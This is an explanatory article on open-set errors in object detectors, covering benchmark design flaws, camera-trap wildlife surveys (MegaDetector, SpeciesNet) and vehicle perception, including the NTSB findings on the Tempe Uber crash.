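Suppose a camera photographs a street with a car, a pedestrian and a loose horse. An image classifier trained on the ten BDD100K driving classes gives one answer for the whole photograph, perhaps "car", and a filter can reject that answer if it scores the photograph as too unfamiliar. A detector trained on the same classes might return three boxes, labeling the car "car" and both the pedestrian and the horse "pedestrian". Rejecting the whole photograph to remove the wrong label would also discard the two correct detections. Du and colleagues moved the decision from images to objects because one image can be familiar in some regions and unfamiliar in others.

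Rejecting whole images would discard many known objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 1,652 of the 10,000 BDD100K test images contain at least one object outside the ten classes. The average test image has about 19 known objects, so if these 1,652 images are typical, rejecting them would lose about 31,000 known objects. It would also remove about 8,000 unknown objects, but a detector would probably have ignored most of those anyway.

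A detector's false alarms also add up within an image. Developers commonly set a filter to accept 95% of known inputs, so a classifier's filter wrongly rejects one ordinary image in 20. The Faster R-CNN that Lee and colleagues tested produced about 206,000 boxes on the BDD100K test images, or 21 per image. If each box had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, two thirds of ordinary images would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in difficult images, so the real share would be lower. A detector's filter therefore has to act on individual boxes.

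### Silence, missed objects and misplaced boxes

A closed-set classifier has to name a class for every image, so its developer must add some way to reject an input. A detector can already reject a region by leaving it without a box. Dhamija and colleagues stress that detectors make open-set errors despite being trained to reject everything except the listed classes. The correct output for the loose horse is no box, which the detector fails to give.

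Unlike a classifier, a detector can also fail by ignoring an unfamiliar object. Its filter receives only the boxes above the confidence threshold, whereas a classifier's filter receives every image, so an ignored object is never checked. This complicates comparisons between methods. With BDD100K as the training set, Du and colleagues found that their training method, VOS, increased the number of boxes on unknown objects by 25% and the number of those boxes that the filter rejected by 63%. Some of the extra rejections may be of boxes that the ordinary detector would not have drawn.

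A detector chooses the regions it classifies, whereas a classifier is given its input. When a detector encounters an unfamiliar horse, its box might cover only the horse's head, or both the horse and a person leading it, in which case the label "pedestrian" is partly right. The box might also contain only road. *OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich et al., 2024) therefore describes a three-way decision between known object, unknown object and background, whereas a classifier's filter only has to separate known from unknown.

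A filter can still work well when the box is slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the edges of every box until the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, and the AUROC of their PLUM score fell by at most 0.6 points. PLUM averages the features across the box, which discards the object's position inside it, so other scores may be more sensitive to these errors.

Training also differs. If a horse stands behind the car in a classifier's training photograph, the photograph is still labeled "car", and the horse is just part of the scene. In a detector's training photograph, the same horse would be a known unknown, which the detector learns to treat as background.

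In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) selected 228,153 road images from OpenImages to create a dataset called OpenImagesRoad. They kept every image with an unknown object out of training, so every unknown object in their test is new to the detector. Their example of an unseen object is an electric scooter that appears on the roads after a vehicle's training images were collected.

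### What should the detector do with the horse?

It is fairly clear that a classifier should not assign a known class to an unfamiliar image. But researchers disagree about what a detector should do with an unfamiliar object, partly because they have different uses in mind and partly because they disagree about whether "unknown object" has a usable definition.

One view is that a detector should draw no box on an unfamiliar object. In the tests of Dhamija and colleagues, and in earlier tests by Miller and colleagues, a detector that does this makes no error. The user supplied a list of classes and wants those objects found. A street also contains litter bins, benches, drain covers and shop signs, and a box on each would make the requested detections hard to see. This behavior is also easy to test, because an evaluator only has to check the boxes that the detector reports.

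Inkawhich and colleagues object that a detector could meet this standard perfectly and still be dangerous. A vehicle has to avoid obstacles that nobody listed, and a medical system has to find abnormalities absent from its training images. Joseph wants unknown objects flagged for another reason, so that a person can label the interesting ones and the detector can learn them as new classes.

The same detector can do well under one view and badly under the other. Inkawhich and colleagues average a detector's mAP on known classes over 21 settings of its filter, chosen so that it finds 0%, 5%, 10%, up to 100% of the unknown objects. A setting that the detector cannot reach counts as zero. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 60% and never draws a box on an unknown object. It makes no open-set errors, but it can reach only the 0% setting, so its average is 60% divided by 21, or about 2.9%.

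Du and colleagues take a position in between. They want every box the detector keeps to lie on a known object, but they leave open whether it should also find unknown ones. Their filter labels the horse "unknown" if the detector has drawn a box on it and otherwise does nothing.

#### The argument that "unknown object" is ill-defined

*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that finding every unknown object is an ill-posed task. In classification, "unknown" can mean "anything but known", because someone has already chosen the image and the only question is which class it belongs to. A detector first has to decide what to report. A closed list of classes settles that, but nobody can list every class that might appear.

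Hosoya and colleagues argue that "object" has no fixed meaning, so telling a detector to report every object does not settle what it should report. A car has wheels, side mirrors and headlights, and whether these count as separate objects depends on the application. Many things in COCO's photographs are unlabelled, so an evaluator cannot tell whether an extra box on a tyre is a correct detection of an unlabelled object or a mistake. Ammar and colleagues raise the same question about trees, buildings and clothing.

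Hosoya and colleagues propose restricting unknown objects to a super-class, a broader category that also contains the known classes. For example, a phone app that recognises some animal species should flag an unfamiliar animal but ignore a bicycle. Similarly, a driver-assistance system trained on one region's traffic signs should flag an unfamiliar sign in another region. With this restriction, an evaluator can label all the animals or signs in the test images and measure precision as well as recall.

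Hosoya and colleagues tested this version of the task on animals, vehicles, bird species and traffic signs. Three methods designed for unknown objects, including VOS, were no better, and sometimes worse, at finding the unknown classes than a standard detector with a simple rule based on the uncertainty of its class scores. The researchers had expected the shared super-class to make the task easier, because unknown animals look like known ones. The resemblance probably helps a detector find them, but the results on near unknowns suggest that it also makes a wrong known-class label more likely.

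Choosing the super-class is also difficult. The detector should ignore the loose horse as background if the super-class is "vehicles", but flag it if the super-class is "things that move on roads". Hosoya and colleagues concede that the choice is arbitrary and has no mathematical definition. Ammar and colleagues allow several super-classes at once, which suits a street better. In OpenImagesRoad, they divided each super-class into known and unknown classes (50 and 113 in total) and removed classes for parts of objects. A box on anything outside the super-classes counts as a false detection.

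The table applies the four aims to the horse and to a litter bin, with vehicles and animals as the super-classes.

| Aim | Loose horse | Litter bin |
|---|---|---|
| Report known classes only | No box | No box |
| Filter the boxes that the detector draws | "Unknown" if it has a box | "Unknown" if it has a box |
| Find all unknown objects in the super-classes | "Unknown" | No box |
| Find every unknown object | "Unknown" | "Unknown" |

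Hosoya and colleagues have a strong argument against the aim in the last row. Inkawhich and colleagues run into the same problem. Because no dataset labels every object, they consider precision on unknown objects impossible to measure and use recall with 100 boxes per image instead. That measure does not penalise boxes on tyres or shadows, so it cannot show whether the flags would be useful.

The argument is much weaker against the idea of an open-set error. A tyre labelled "bottle" is mislabelled whether or not a tyre counts as an object in its own right. Hosoya and colleagues accept this, and they consider it feasible to evaluate a detector that should report only known objects. The difficulty returns in error rates such as nOSE, which divide by the number of unknown objects. If annotators label the wheels of a hundred unlisted tractors separately, the denominator grows by several hundred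 and the error rate falls, although the detector has not changed.

None of the four aims suits every use. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a security system should concentrate on people and cars and ignore unrelated objects, while a household robot needs to notice things nobody anticipated. Under all four aims, the detector should not call the horse a pedestrian.

### What goes wrong when a test labels whole images

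The benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced with VOS borrows its design from image classification. It pairs the ordinary test images for the known classes (4,952 from VOC or 10,000 from BDD100K) with "OOD images", which should contain no known object. The OOD images from COCO number 930 for the VOC detector and 1,880 for the BDD100K detector. Both detectors also run on 1,761 OOD images from OpenImages.

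Every box on an ordinary test image counts as a known object, and every box on an OOD image as an unknown one. FPR95 is therefore the share of boxes from OOD images that pass a filter set to accept 95% of boxes from ordinary images. Lee and colleagues still counted boxes this way in 2026.

The street scene belongs in neither image set, because the benchmark would count some correct decisions as errors. A filter that correctly rejects the "pedestrian" box on the horse is scored as raising a false alarm if the scene is among the BDD100K test images, and one that correctly accepts the box on the car is scored as wrong if the scene is among the OOD images. The benchmark works only if it contains no such mixed photographs. Wu and colleagues checked for them, but their figures are estimates from the second detector mentioned earlier.

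| Finding | VOC detector | BDD100K detector |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects among the detected objects in the OpenImages OOD set | 12.75% | 13.77% |
| Resulting increase in FPR95 | 9.85 points | 5.58 points |
| Ordinary test images with at least one unknown object | 8.69% | 16.52% |

#### Known objects in the OOD images

A filter should accept known objects wherever they appear, so a good filter loses the most from this mistake. Let q be the share of known objects among the boxes on the OOD images, and r the share of genuinely unknown objects that the filter accepts. If it accepts 95% of the known objects there too, then

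measured FPR95 = 0.95q + (1 − q)r

The measured value exceeds the true value r by q(0.95 − r). When q is 12.75%, a filter that accepts half of the unknown objects looks 5.7 percentage points worse than it is, and one that accepts none looks 12.1 points worse.

By this formula, an increase of 9.85 points on VOC would require a filter that accepts only 18% of unknown objects, which is better than any filter Wu and colleagues tested on this pairing. They measured the increase by removing every affected image, which also removed any boxes on unknown objects in those images. This may explain the rest of the increase. Such details matter because the sets are small. Lee and colleagues counted only 1,312 boxes from the BDD100K detector on the OpenImages set, so 13 boxes change the FPR95 by about one point.

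#### Unknown objects in the ordinary test images

The opposite mistake, leaving unknown objects in the VOC test images, affects the filter's cut-off. Wu and colleagues show VOC test images with penguins and camels, which are not VOC classes. If the detector calls a camel "horse" and the filter rejects it, the benchmark counts the rejection against the 5% of boxes that the filter may reject. The evaluator then has to loosen the cut-off, which lets more unknown objects through in the OOD test set.

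A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Lee and colleagues counted 17,155 boxes on the VOC test images, so the filter is allowed to reject about 858 of them. Wu and colleagues estimate that the same images contain 746 unknown objects. If the detector gave a quarter of these a known label and the filter rejected all of those, they would account for more than a fifth of the allowed rejections. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect on FPR95, because that would require checking the label of nearly every box.

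Wu and colleagues also identify unusual members of the known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, as a cause of high FPR95. Removing these objects lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour filter from 53.8% to 44.7% on VOC and OpenImages. This is weaker evidence of a fault in the benchmark, because a deployed filter will have to accept such objects. Removing them was also bound to help this filter, because Wu and colleagues found them with a distance measure of the kind it uses.

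#### Known and unknown objects from different collections

The faults that Wu and colleagues found make filters look worse than they are. Taking known and unknown objects from different photograph collections can have the opposite effect, because a score may depend partly on which collection a photograph came from.

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, tested how much this matters. They first compared known objects from VOC with unknown objects from COCO, as the benchmark does, and then took both from COCO while still using detectors trained on VOC. The table compares VOS with two simple scores from an ordinary detector: the highest softmax probability and the highest raw score.

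| Score | FPR95, VOC against COCO | FPR95, both from COCO | AUROC, VOC against COCO | AUROC, both from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.3% | 81.6% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Highest raw score | 63.9% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| VOS | 49.1% | 81.7% | 87.5% | 74.4% |

In the usual comparison, the share of unknown objects accepted as known is 25 percentage points lower with VOS than with the softmax probability. When all the photographs come from COCO, that advantage disappears, and the highest raw score, which needs no special training, does better than VOS.

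The experiment removes the difference between the collections, but it also takes the known objects from photographs unlike those in training, which can make real horses and cars look less familiar. Caldarella and colleagues attribute the result to both changes. The second makes the test harder but also more realistic, because a detector in use rarely sees photographs from its training collection. Some scores are much less affected than others. The AUROC of the highest raw score fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 13.1 for VOS.

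Mislabelled objects raise FPR95, and the difference between collections can lower it. Both effects vary with the filter, so no single correction can fix the published figures. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid both problems by testing on images that contain known and unknown objects together. They match each box to the annotations and sort it into known, unknown or background. They treat some of a dataset's labelled classes as unknown so that the unknown objects have annotations. Objects that nobody labelled still end up in the background group, so this method also depends on a list of labelled classes.

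### One model for images and objects

Recent methods try to extend image-level filtering to single objects using vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. *RUNA* (2025) finds that image-level methods based on CLIP have limitations when applied to objects, and uses two encoders to add context from around the object. *UNI-OOD* (CVPR 2026) traces the difficulty to the assumption that each image has one dominant object. It uses one model for both whole images and single objects, without being told which it is given, and combines details from inside the object's box with its surroundings. It reports better results than *RUNA* and other earlier methods on standard tests of both tasks.

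Context can help, since a blurred brown shape is easier to recognise as a horse beside a fence than in a tight crop. But the surroundings also differ between photograph collections, so a method that uses them could benefit from the shortcut that Caldarella and colleagues found. *UNI-OOD* aims to separate useful evidence from these accidental associations. A direct check would be to repeat its object-level tests using photographs from a single collection, or to score boxes that contain no object, as Lee and colleagues did for PLUM.

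## What does the error do to wildlife surveys with camera traps?

Ecologists fix camera traps to trees or posts, and body heat or movement triggers them. The pictures show which species live where and when they are active. Wind and sunlight also trigger the cameras, so many pictures are empty. In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, cameras took 1,726,954 images. Software kept 186,861 as likely to show an animal, and volunteers judged 22,714 of those to be empty.

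The volunteers in that study also named the species. A program that does this usually chooses from a fixed list, so it can record an animal that isn't on the list as a different species.

### Where the error enters

Automated surveys commonly use two programs in sequence. The first is usually Microsoft's MegaDetector, which has only three classes: animal, person and vehicle. The second is a classifier that names the species in each cropped "animal" box. Schneider, Lindner and colleagues trained such a classifier on 25 mammals and 63 birds of Central European forests in *Recognizing European mammals and birds in camera trap images*. They added an "empty" class for boxes that MegaDetector wrongly draws on tree trunks or rocks.

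If a wallaby escaped from a German zoo and passed one of these cameras, MegaDetector would correctly label it "animal". The classifier would then have to choose from 89 labels, none of which is "wallaby". It could choose "empty", but "hare" is more likely because a wallaby looks much more like a hare than like an empty scene. The broad "animal" class therefore only moves the open-set error from the detector to the classifier.

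MegaDetector may also pass more unlisted animals to the classifier, because it misses few animals, whereas the detectors trained on PASCAL VOC ignored many unfamiliar objects. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) found that MegaDetector's sixth version detected about 97% of the animals in a set of British images. If it does nearly as well on other species, almost every unlisted animal reaches the classifier.

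Other projects use a single detector that finds and names animals in one step. Such a detector can label a species missing from its list as one that is on it, as with the elephant labelled "cow". For example, a detector whose list of regional species includes wolves but not foxes may label a fox "wolf".

### Empty vegetation and unfamiliar places

Two other problems put wrong names into survey records. The first is that detectors sometimes draw boxes with no animal in them. In *Minimizing Human Labor for In-the-Wild Camera Trap Processing Pipeline*, Chen and Reibman describe a check of 8,000 randomly chosen boxes that MegaDetector v4 had drawn on videos from Senegal. It found that 2,586 of them (32.3%) contained only background. On labelled images from Snapshot Serengeti, a Tanzanian collection, the rate was 3.16%. The gap was mainly due to empty footage, as the rate was only 2.91% on 200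 Senegalese images that all contained animals.

The next version had the same problem. In one batch from Senegal, 35.3% of the images with detections contained a false one. Chen and Reibman reduced this to 8.2% by rejecting objects that kept appearing in the same position. This filter works on branches and rocks but would not catch the wallaby.

A classifier without an "empty" class has to label a box on vegetation as an animal. In Fergus's test, one such classifier reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty images, most often a cat. Most of these boxes were on background, so they were not open-set errors.

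The second problem is a species that is on the classifier's list but appears in an unfamiliar place. Because a fixed camera photographs the same scene for months, a classifier can learn the scenery along with the animals. The review *From pixels to conservation* cites 96.6% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, but only 60–70% when models trained on Serengeti images are used on images from other African ecosystems. Newer models may do better. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for an African model on 27,678 images from datasets outside its training set. More varied training images can help with this problem because the correct name is already on the list.

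### SpeciesNet's safeguards

Google's SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a classifier that has one of the longest category lists in the field. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that the classifier has 2,498 categories and was trained on more than 65 million images. The list still has gaps, so WildObs, an Australian group, had to retrain the classifier to recognise local species such as the musky rat-kangaroo.

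The documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet* describes two safeguards against wrong names. The first, geofencing, applies when the user supplies a country. If the most likely species is ruled out for that country, the program replaces it with a broader group that does occur there. Without this step, the program might report a kangaroo in England.

The second safeguard, called rollup, applies when the score for a species is too low. The program moves up through genus, family, order and class until it reaches a group with a high enough score. If no rule gives an answer, the program returns "animal" or "unknown".

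Suppose a wild cat that isn't on the classifier's species list scores 0.35 for ocelot, 0.30 for margay and 0.20 for other cats (invented numbers). No single species scores high, but the cat family totals 0.85, so the program can correctly report "cat family". If the same animal scores 0.90 for ocelot alone, the program reports an ocelot. Rolling up to a broader group therefore helps when the classifier splits its score among related species, but not when it is confident in one wrong species.

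*Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) demonstrates rollup on 13 Australian images, mostly of feral pigs. For one image, the classifier's best guess was a large-antlered muntjac, an Asian deer, with a score of 0.21. The program reported only the order that includes both pigs and deer. Sharma and Zhao also warn that geofencing can suppress the correct name for an escaped or introduced animal.

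A study of bat calls gives some evidence that a species missing from a classifier's list can still be identified from its genus and location. *ChiroEcho* (2026) removed two pipistrelle species from a classifier's list, and the classifier then assigned all their calls to the wrong species. When the program instead predicted the genus and used the location to choose a species, it correctly identified 69.5% of the recordings of one species and 95.4% of those of the other. This method requires a good list of the species in each place, including those the classifier cannot name.

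Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet detects 99.4% of images containing animals when tested on camera-trap projects held out from training. It gives a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are correct. Overall, about 78% of its labels are correct species names, 5% are wrong species names and 17% are broader labels. Birch and Morris give no separate figure for animals outside the 2,498 categories. These animals may make up a small share of the test but a large share of the wrong names.

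### The Big Five experiment

*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second step of the pipeline on unlisted animals. The aim was to recognise the Big Five (buffalo, elephants, lions, leopards and rhinos) without training on every other species in the region. The paper argues that existing wildlife classifiers, including SpeciesNet, assume a closed world, so they label unlisted species as listed ones, usually with too much confidence.

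Muthivhi and colleagues used MegaDetector to crop animals from public camera-trap images. They obtained 132,142 crops of the Big Five and 5,000 of each of six other species: impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo. Most of these six species resemble one of the Big Five. For example, a cheetah's spots can look like a leopard's in poor light. The researchers left four pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small classifier with five outputs on the features from each. They then compared methods of rejecting animals from the six other species.

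One of their own methods averages the features of each listed species and finds the average closest to a new image's features. It accepts the classifier's answer only if that average belongs to the same species. The table compares this agreement check with the highest softmax score and with GROOD, an earlier method that uses both features and classifier outputs. All the results are for a network trained on ImageNet's general photographs, which did better than the three trained on wildlife.

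| Animal | No filter | Highest softmax score | Agreement check | GROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant, correctly named | 90.4% | 64.5% | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Buffalo, correctly named | 95.1% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 69.3% |
| Lion, correctly named | 90.5% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 66.3% |
| Leopard, correctly named | 95.8% | 94.6% | 92.8% | 78.4% |
| Rhino, correctly named | 52.9% | 15.6% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Unlisted animals, rejected | none | 71.8% | 88.7% | 89.3% |

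Without a filter, the classifier gives every unlisted animal a Big Five name because it has no other output, so to this extent the claim about closed-world models is true by construction. The softmax filter rejects most of the unlisted animals but also most of the rhinos, which were already the hardest of the five to recognise. The agreement check avoids this loss, but it still rejects or misnames 30% of the elephants.

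The softmax result is probably better than a survey team would get, because Muthivhi and colleagues chose the threshold using other images of the same six unlisted species. A survey team would have no such images of an animal it didn't expect.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about SpeciesNet. Muthivhi and colleagues converted its weights to another software format, added a new five-way output, and left out geofencing and rollup. Their version recognised only 8.4% of the lions. They caution that they cannot guarantee the conversion was accurate, and it may well have damaged the network.

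A follow-up, *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025), reports better separation with a newer wildlife network and ten African animal groups. With the filter set to keep 95% of the listed animals, the softmax score still accepted 19% of the unlisted ones, and the paper's improved agreement score accepted 15%. For a second classifier, for Swedish animals, the figures were 29% and 17%. But the unlisted animals in the Swedish test were African species such as zebras and giraffes. A raccoon dog spreading into Sweden would be a more realistic and probably harder test.

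### Would a longer list solve the problem?

Listing more species prevents some open-set errors, but it also gives the classifier more wrong answers to choose from. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) compared classifiers that chose among the species at each camera with classifiers that chose among 1,096 classes. All of them were less accurate with the longer list. (The paper calls this longer list "open-set", although the correct species is still on it.)

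Fergus's British test shows both sides of this trade-off. He compared SpeciesNet with DeepFaune, a European classifier, and with two versions of DeepFaune he had retrained on 28 British classes. SpeciesNet labelled the exact species, or correctly labelled the frame as empty, in 59.0% of 20,212 images. Many of its other labels were broad, including 2,609 for "rabbit and hare family". When Fergus accepted some of these broader labels, SpeciesNet's score rose to 73.4%.

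DeepFaune has no class for muntjac, a small Asian deer that is invasive in Britain, so it could not identify the muntjac in the three images that contained one. Fergus's own classifiers had the class, but the newer one labeled 242 images as muntjac, all wrongly, and 203 of those showed roe deer. Adding the class had replaced a possible open-set error with many confusions between known classes.

The test provides little evidence about other unlisted animals, because Fergus kept only empty frames and photographs of 14 species on his classifiers' list. This reduced the set from 25,051 candidate photographs to 21,640. It was a reasonable way to compare the classifiers, but a survey team cannot remove unlisted animals in advance.

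### How false records change a map

Ecologists often use camera traps to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives. They divide the survey into periods, such as weeks, and note whether each camera recorded the species in each period. One picture is enough to mark the species as present, so a single wrong label can record it at a site where it is absent.

A standard occupancy model corrects for animals that the cameras missed. If D is the share of sites with at least one record, K the number of weeks, and p the chance of a record in any week at an occupied site, then

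estimated occupancy = D / (1 − (1 − p)^K)

The model estimates p from how often a species reappears at the sites where cameras recorded it. It treats every record as true.

In a hypothetical survey, cameras run at 100 sites for 10 weeks. A rare species lives at 10 of the sites, and each of these has a 30% chance per week of recording it. At each of the other 90 sites, there is a 2% chance per week that the software labels another animal as this species. The chance of at least one false record at such a site over the whole survey is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The table shows the average results for this species and for a common species with the same error rate.

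| | Rare species | Common species |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where it lives | 10 | 80 |
| True weekly records | 30 | 240 |
| False weekly records | 18 | 4 |
| Sites with at least one record | 26 | 81 |
| Sites occupied, according to the model | 33 | 84 |

The estimate for the rare species is more than three times too high, while the one for the common species is only 5% too high. The rare species has more sites where false records can occur and fewer true records to outweigh them. The correction for missed animals raises its estimate further. Most false records are isolated, so the model estimates a low detection rate and adds seven more sites where the cameras supposedly missed the species.

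This example spreads the false records evenly, but real open-set errors may cluster. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) found that each unlisted kind of plankton was mostly labeled as one or a few listed kinds. If camera-trap errors follow the same pattern, a detector could repeatedly label a common, unlisted farmland species as one rare forest species, which would then seem to thrive on farmland.

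Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, measured the effect of wrong labels in real surveys with 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal. They fitted the same occupancy models to labels from experts and from neural networks, keeping only network labels with at least 70% confidence. The two sets of labels gave similar estimates of the number of species at each site and of how some common species respond to human pressure, but the estimates agreed less closely for rare and similar-looking species.

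The expert labels showed that sambar, a large deer, were more likely to occupy sites in a Nepalese national park than sites outside its buffer zone. The standard network missed this difference. Some networks trained on fewer or deliberately mislabelled images did find it, but apparently by accident, because they increasingly labelled other species as sambar. Bevan and colleagues conclude that false positives were producing spurious patterns. Most of these false positives were confusions between known classes, but an occupancy model would treat a false record from an animal outside those classes the same way.

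It is hard to say how many published estimates contain such errors. *Confidence Thresholds* (Anschau, Denman and colleagues, 2026) states that automatic identification is not yet common in estimates of animal density or abundance. Where people still check every species label, they can catch the error before it affects the estimate.

### Rare, invasive and newly arrived species

The error can create false records of a rare species on the classifier's list, as in the worked example, and it can also hide a species that isn't on the list. Paez Salamanca (2026) notes in *Is conservation AI ready?* that a classifier that can't abstain may give an unlisted animal the name of the most similar species on its list. He considers this most serious in surveys that aim to discover which species live at a site. If five pictures of an unlisted deer are labeled as roe deer and added to 5,000 pictures of real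 roe deer, the estimate for roe deer barely changes, but the survey loses its only evidence of the other species.

Newly arrived species are especially likely to be mislabelled because developers choose the list of classes before the species arrive. Sharma and Zhao warn that a species may also be on a worldwide list but ruled out by a country filter. SpeciesNet would then report a broader group, which at least gives a reviewer a reason to check the image. A regional classifier with no such fallback could label the first muntjac in a new area "roe deer". This could delay the response to an invasive species, which is usually easiest to control while its numbers are low.

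Checking by hand catches false records much more easily than lost ones. Someone could look through all 242 of Fergus's supposed muntjac images in an hour or so and reject them. To find a deer of an unlisted species among the images labelled roe deer, they would have to look through the thousands of images that the software was supposed to save them from checking.

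## What does the error do in vehicle perception?

A human reviewer can correct a wrong label in a wildlife survey later, but an automated vehicle has to act on its labels within a second or two. The danger depends on how the rest of the software uses the label. If a detector labels a loose horse "pedestrian", the vehicle may stop as it would for a person. The software may instead use the label to predict that the horse will move at walking pace, and the vehicle may then drive into its path.

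### From a box to the brakes

Vehicle software usually works in four steps. Detectors find objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and give each object a class. A tracker then matches each object to its earlier positions and computes its speed and direction. A predictor estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those places.

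The simplest prediction needs no class:

x(t) = x₀ + vt

Here x₀ is the object's current position, v its measured velocity and t the time ahead. The formula assumes that the velocity stays constant, so developers often add what they know about each class. For example, cars tend to follow their lanes, while pedestrians can stop or turn at any moment. The class matters most when the object is standing still or the tracker has only just found it, because its measured motion is then of little use for predicting where it will go.

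Suppose a vehicle travels at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from a horse that stands 6 metres to the side of its lane (the numbers are invented). The vehicle will draw level with the horse in 2.9 seconds. If the detector labels the horse a pedestrian and the software caps a pedestrian's speed at 1.5 metres per second, the software predicts that the horse can cover at most 4.3 metres in that time and will not reach the lane. A horse bolting at 8 metres per second would cover the 6 metres in less than a second.

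The same wrong label does no harm if the horse is standing in the middle of the lane, because the vehicle has to brake whether the object is a horse or a pedestrian. A developer who looked only at collisions would never notice this open-set error. A wrong label can also cause needless braking, for instance if the detector labels a chair left at the kerb "pedestrian" and the software predicts that it will move into the road.

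If the detector draws no box, the later steps have nothing to track or avoid. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vehicle also has no sign that it has missed something. This is an ignored object rather than an open-set error, and in a vehicle it may well be the worse failure. Raising the confidence threshold to remove a wrong label might improve a wildlife map, but it could leave a vehicle with no warning of the horse.

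### Ten classes and a much longer list of obstacles

The ten classes of BDD100K include no animals, although animals are a common road hazard. Volvo Cars cites more than 20,000 kangaroo collisions a year in Australia. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), drivers in Sweden hit about 20 moose a day, and crashes involving animals kill around 200 people a year in the United States.

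Developers could add moose and kangaroos to the list, but inanimate obstacles are much more varied. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded cardboard boxes, foam blocks, office chairs, ladders, shovels, backpacks, shopping carts and fallen signs on and beside real roads. They placed some of the objects themselves and came across others while driving.

In their dataset, an object outside the 19 known classes counts as an unknown obstacle only if it is on or immediately next to the drivable surface. A bench or bus shelter farther away doesn't count. Selecting objects by location avoids much of the difficulty that Hosoya and colleagues raised about defining an "unknown object". The rule would still exclude the horse in the example until it came close to the road.

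### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It could classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object.

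The class affected the predicted path in two ways. First, the software generally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along it, but assigned no goal to "other" objects. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the vehicle's path. Second, whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had no measured motion from which to predict a path.

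| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
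| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path only for an object it continually classified as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it never classified her as one.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its own limits. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 mph, a full stop within these limits takes about 42 metres, which the SUV covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software was still predicting 2.5 seconds before impact that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

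The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The "vehicle" label was a confusion between known classes rather than an open-set error, because pedestrians and bicyclists were both on the class list. Most of the labels came from lidar data, not from a camera detector, and the sensors detected an object throughout. The crash still shows that class-dependent prediction can be dangerous when the class is wrong or unstable, and an unlisted object would expose a vehicle to the same weakness. An "unknown" label is not automatically safe either, since here it led the software to treat a moving person as stationary.

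The official probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, not the changing labels. The summary of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* attributes that failure to distraction by her phone, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The company then ran a newer version in simulation on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also had other changes, and it classified her correctly, so the simulation can't show how well keeping the earlier positions would have worked with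 a wrong label.

### Kangaroos

In 2015, a Volvo Cars team filmed kangaroos in a nature reserve near Canberra to develop a system that would detect them by radar and camera and brake automatically. Volvo's earlier research had covered moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger and slower. After 18 months of work, the company told Australia's ABC News that it still could not reliably detect kangaroos. According to the World Economic Forum, Volvo Australia's technical manager said that a kangaroo looks farther away in mid-jump and closer when it lands.

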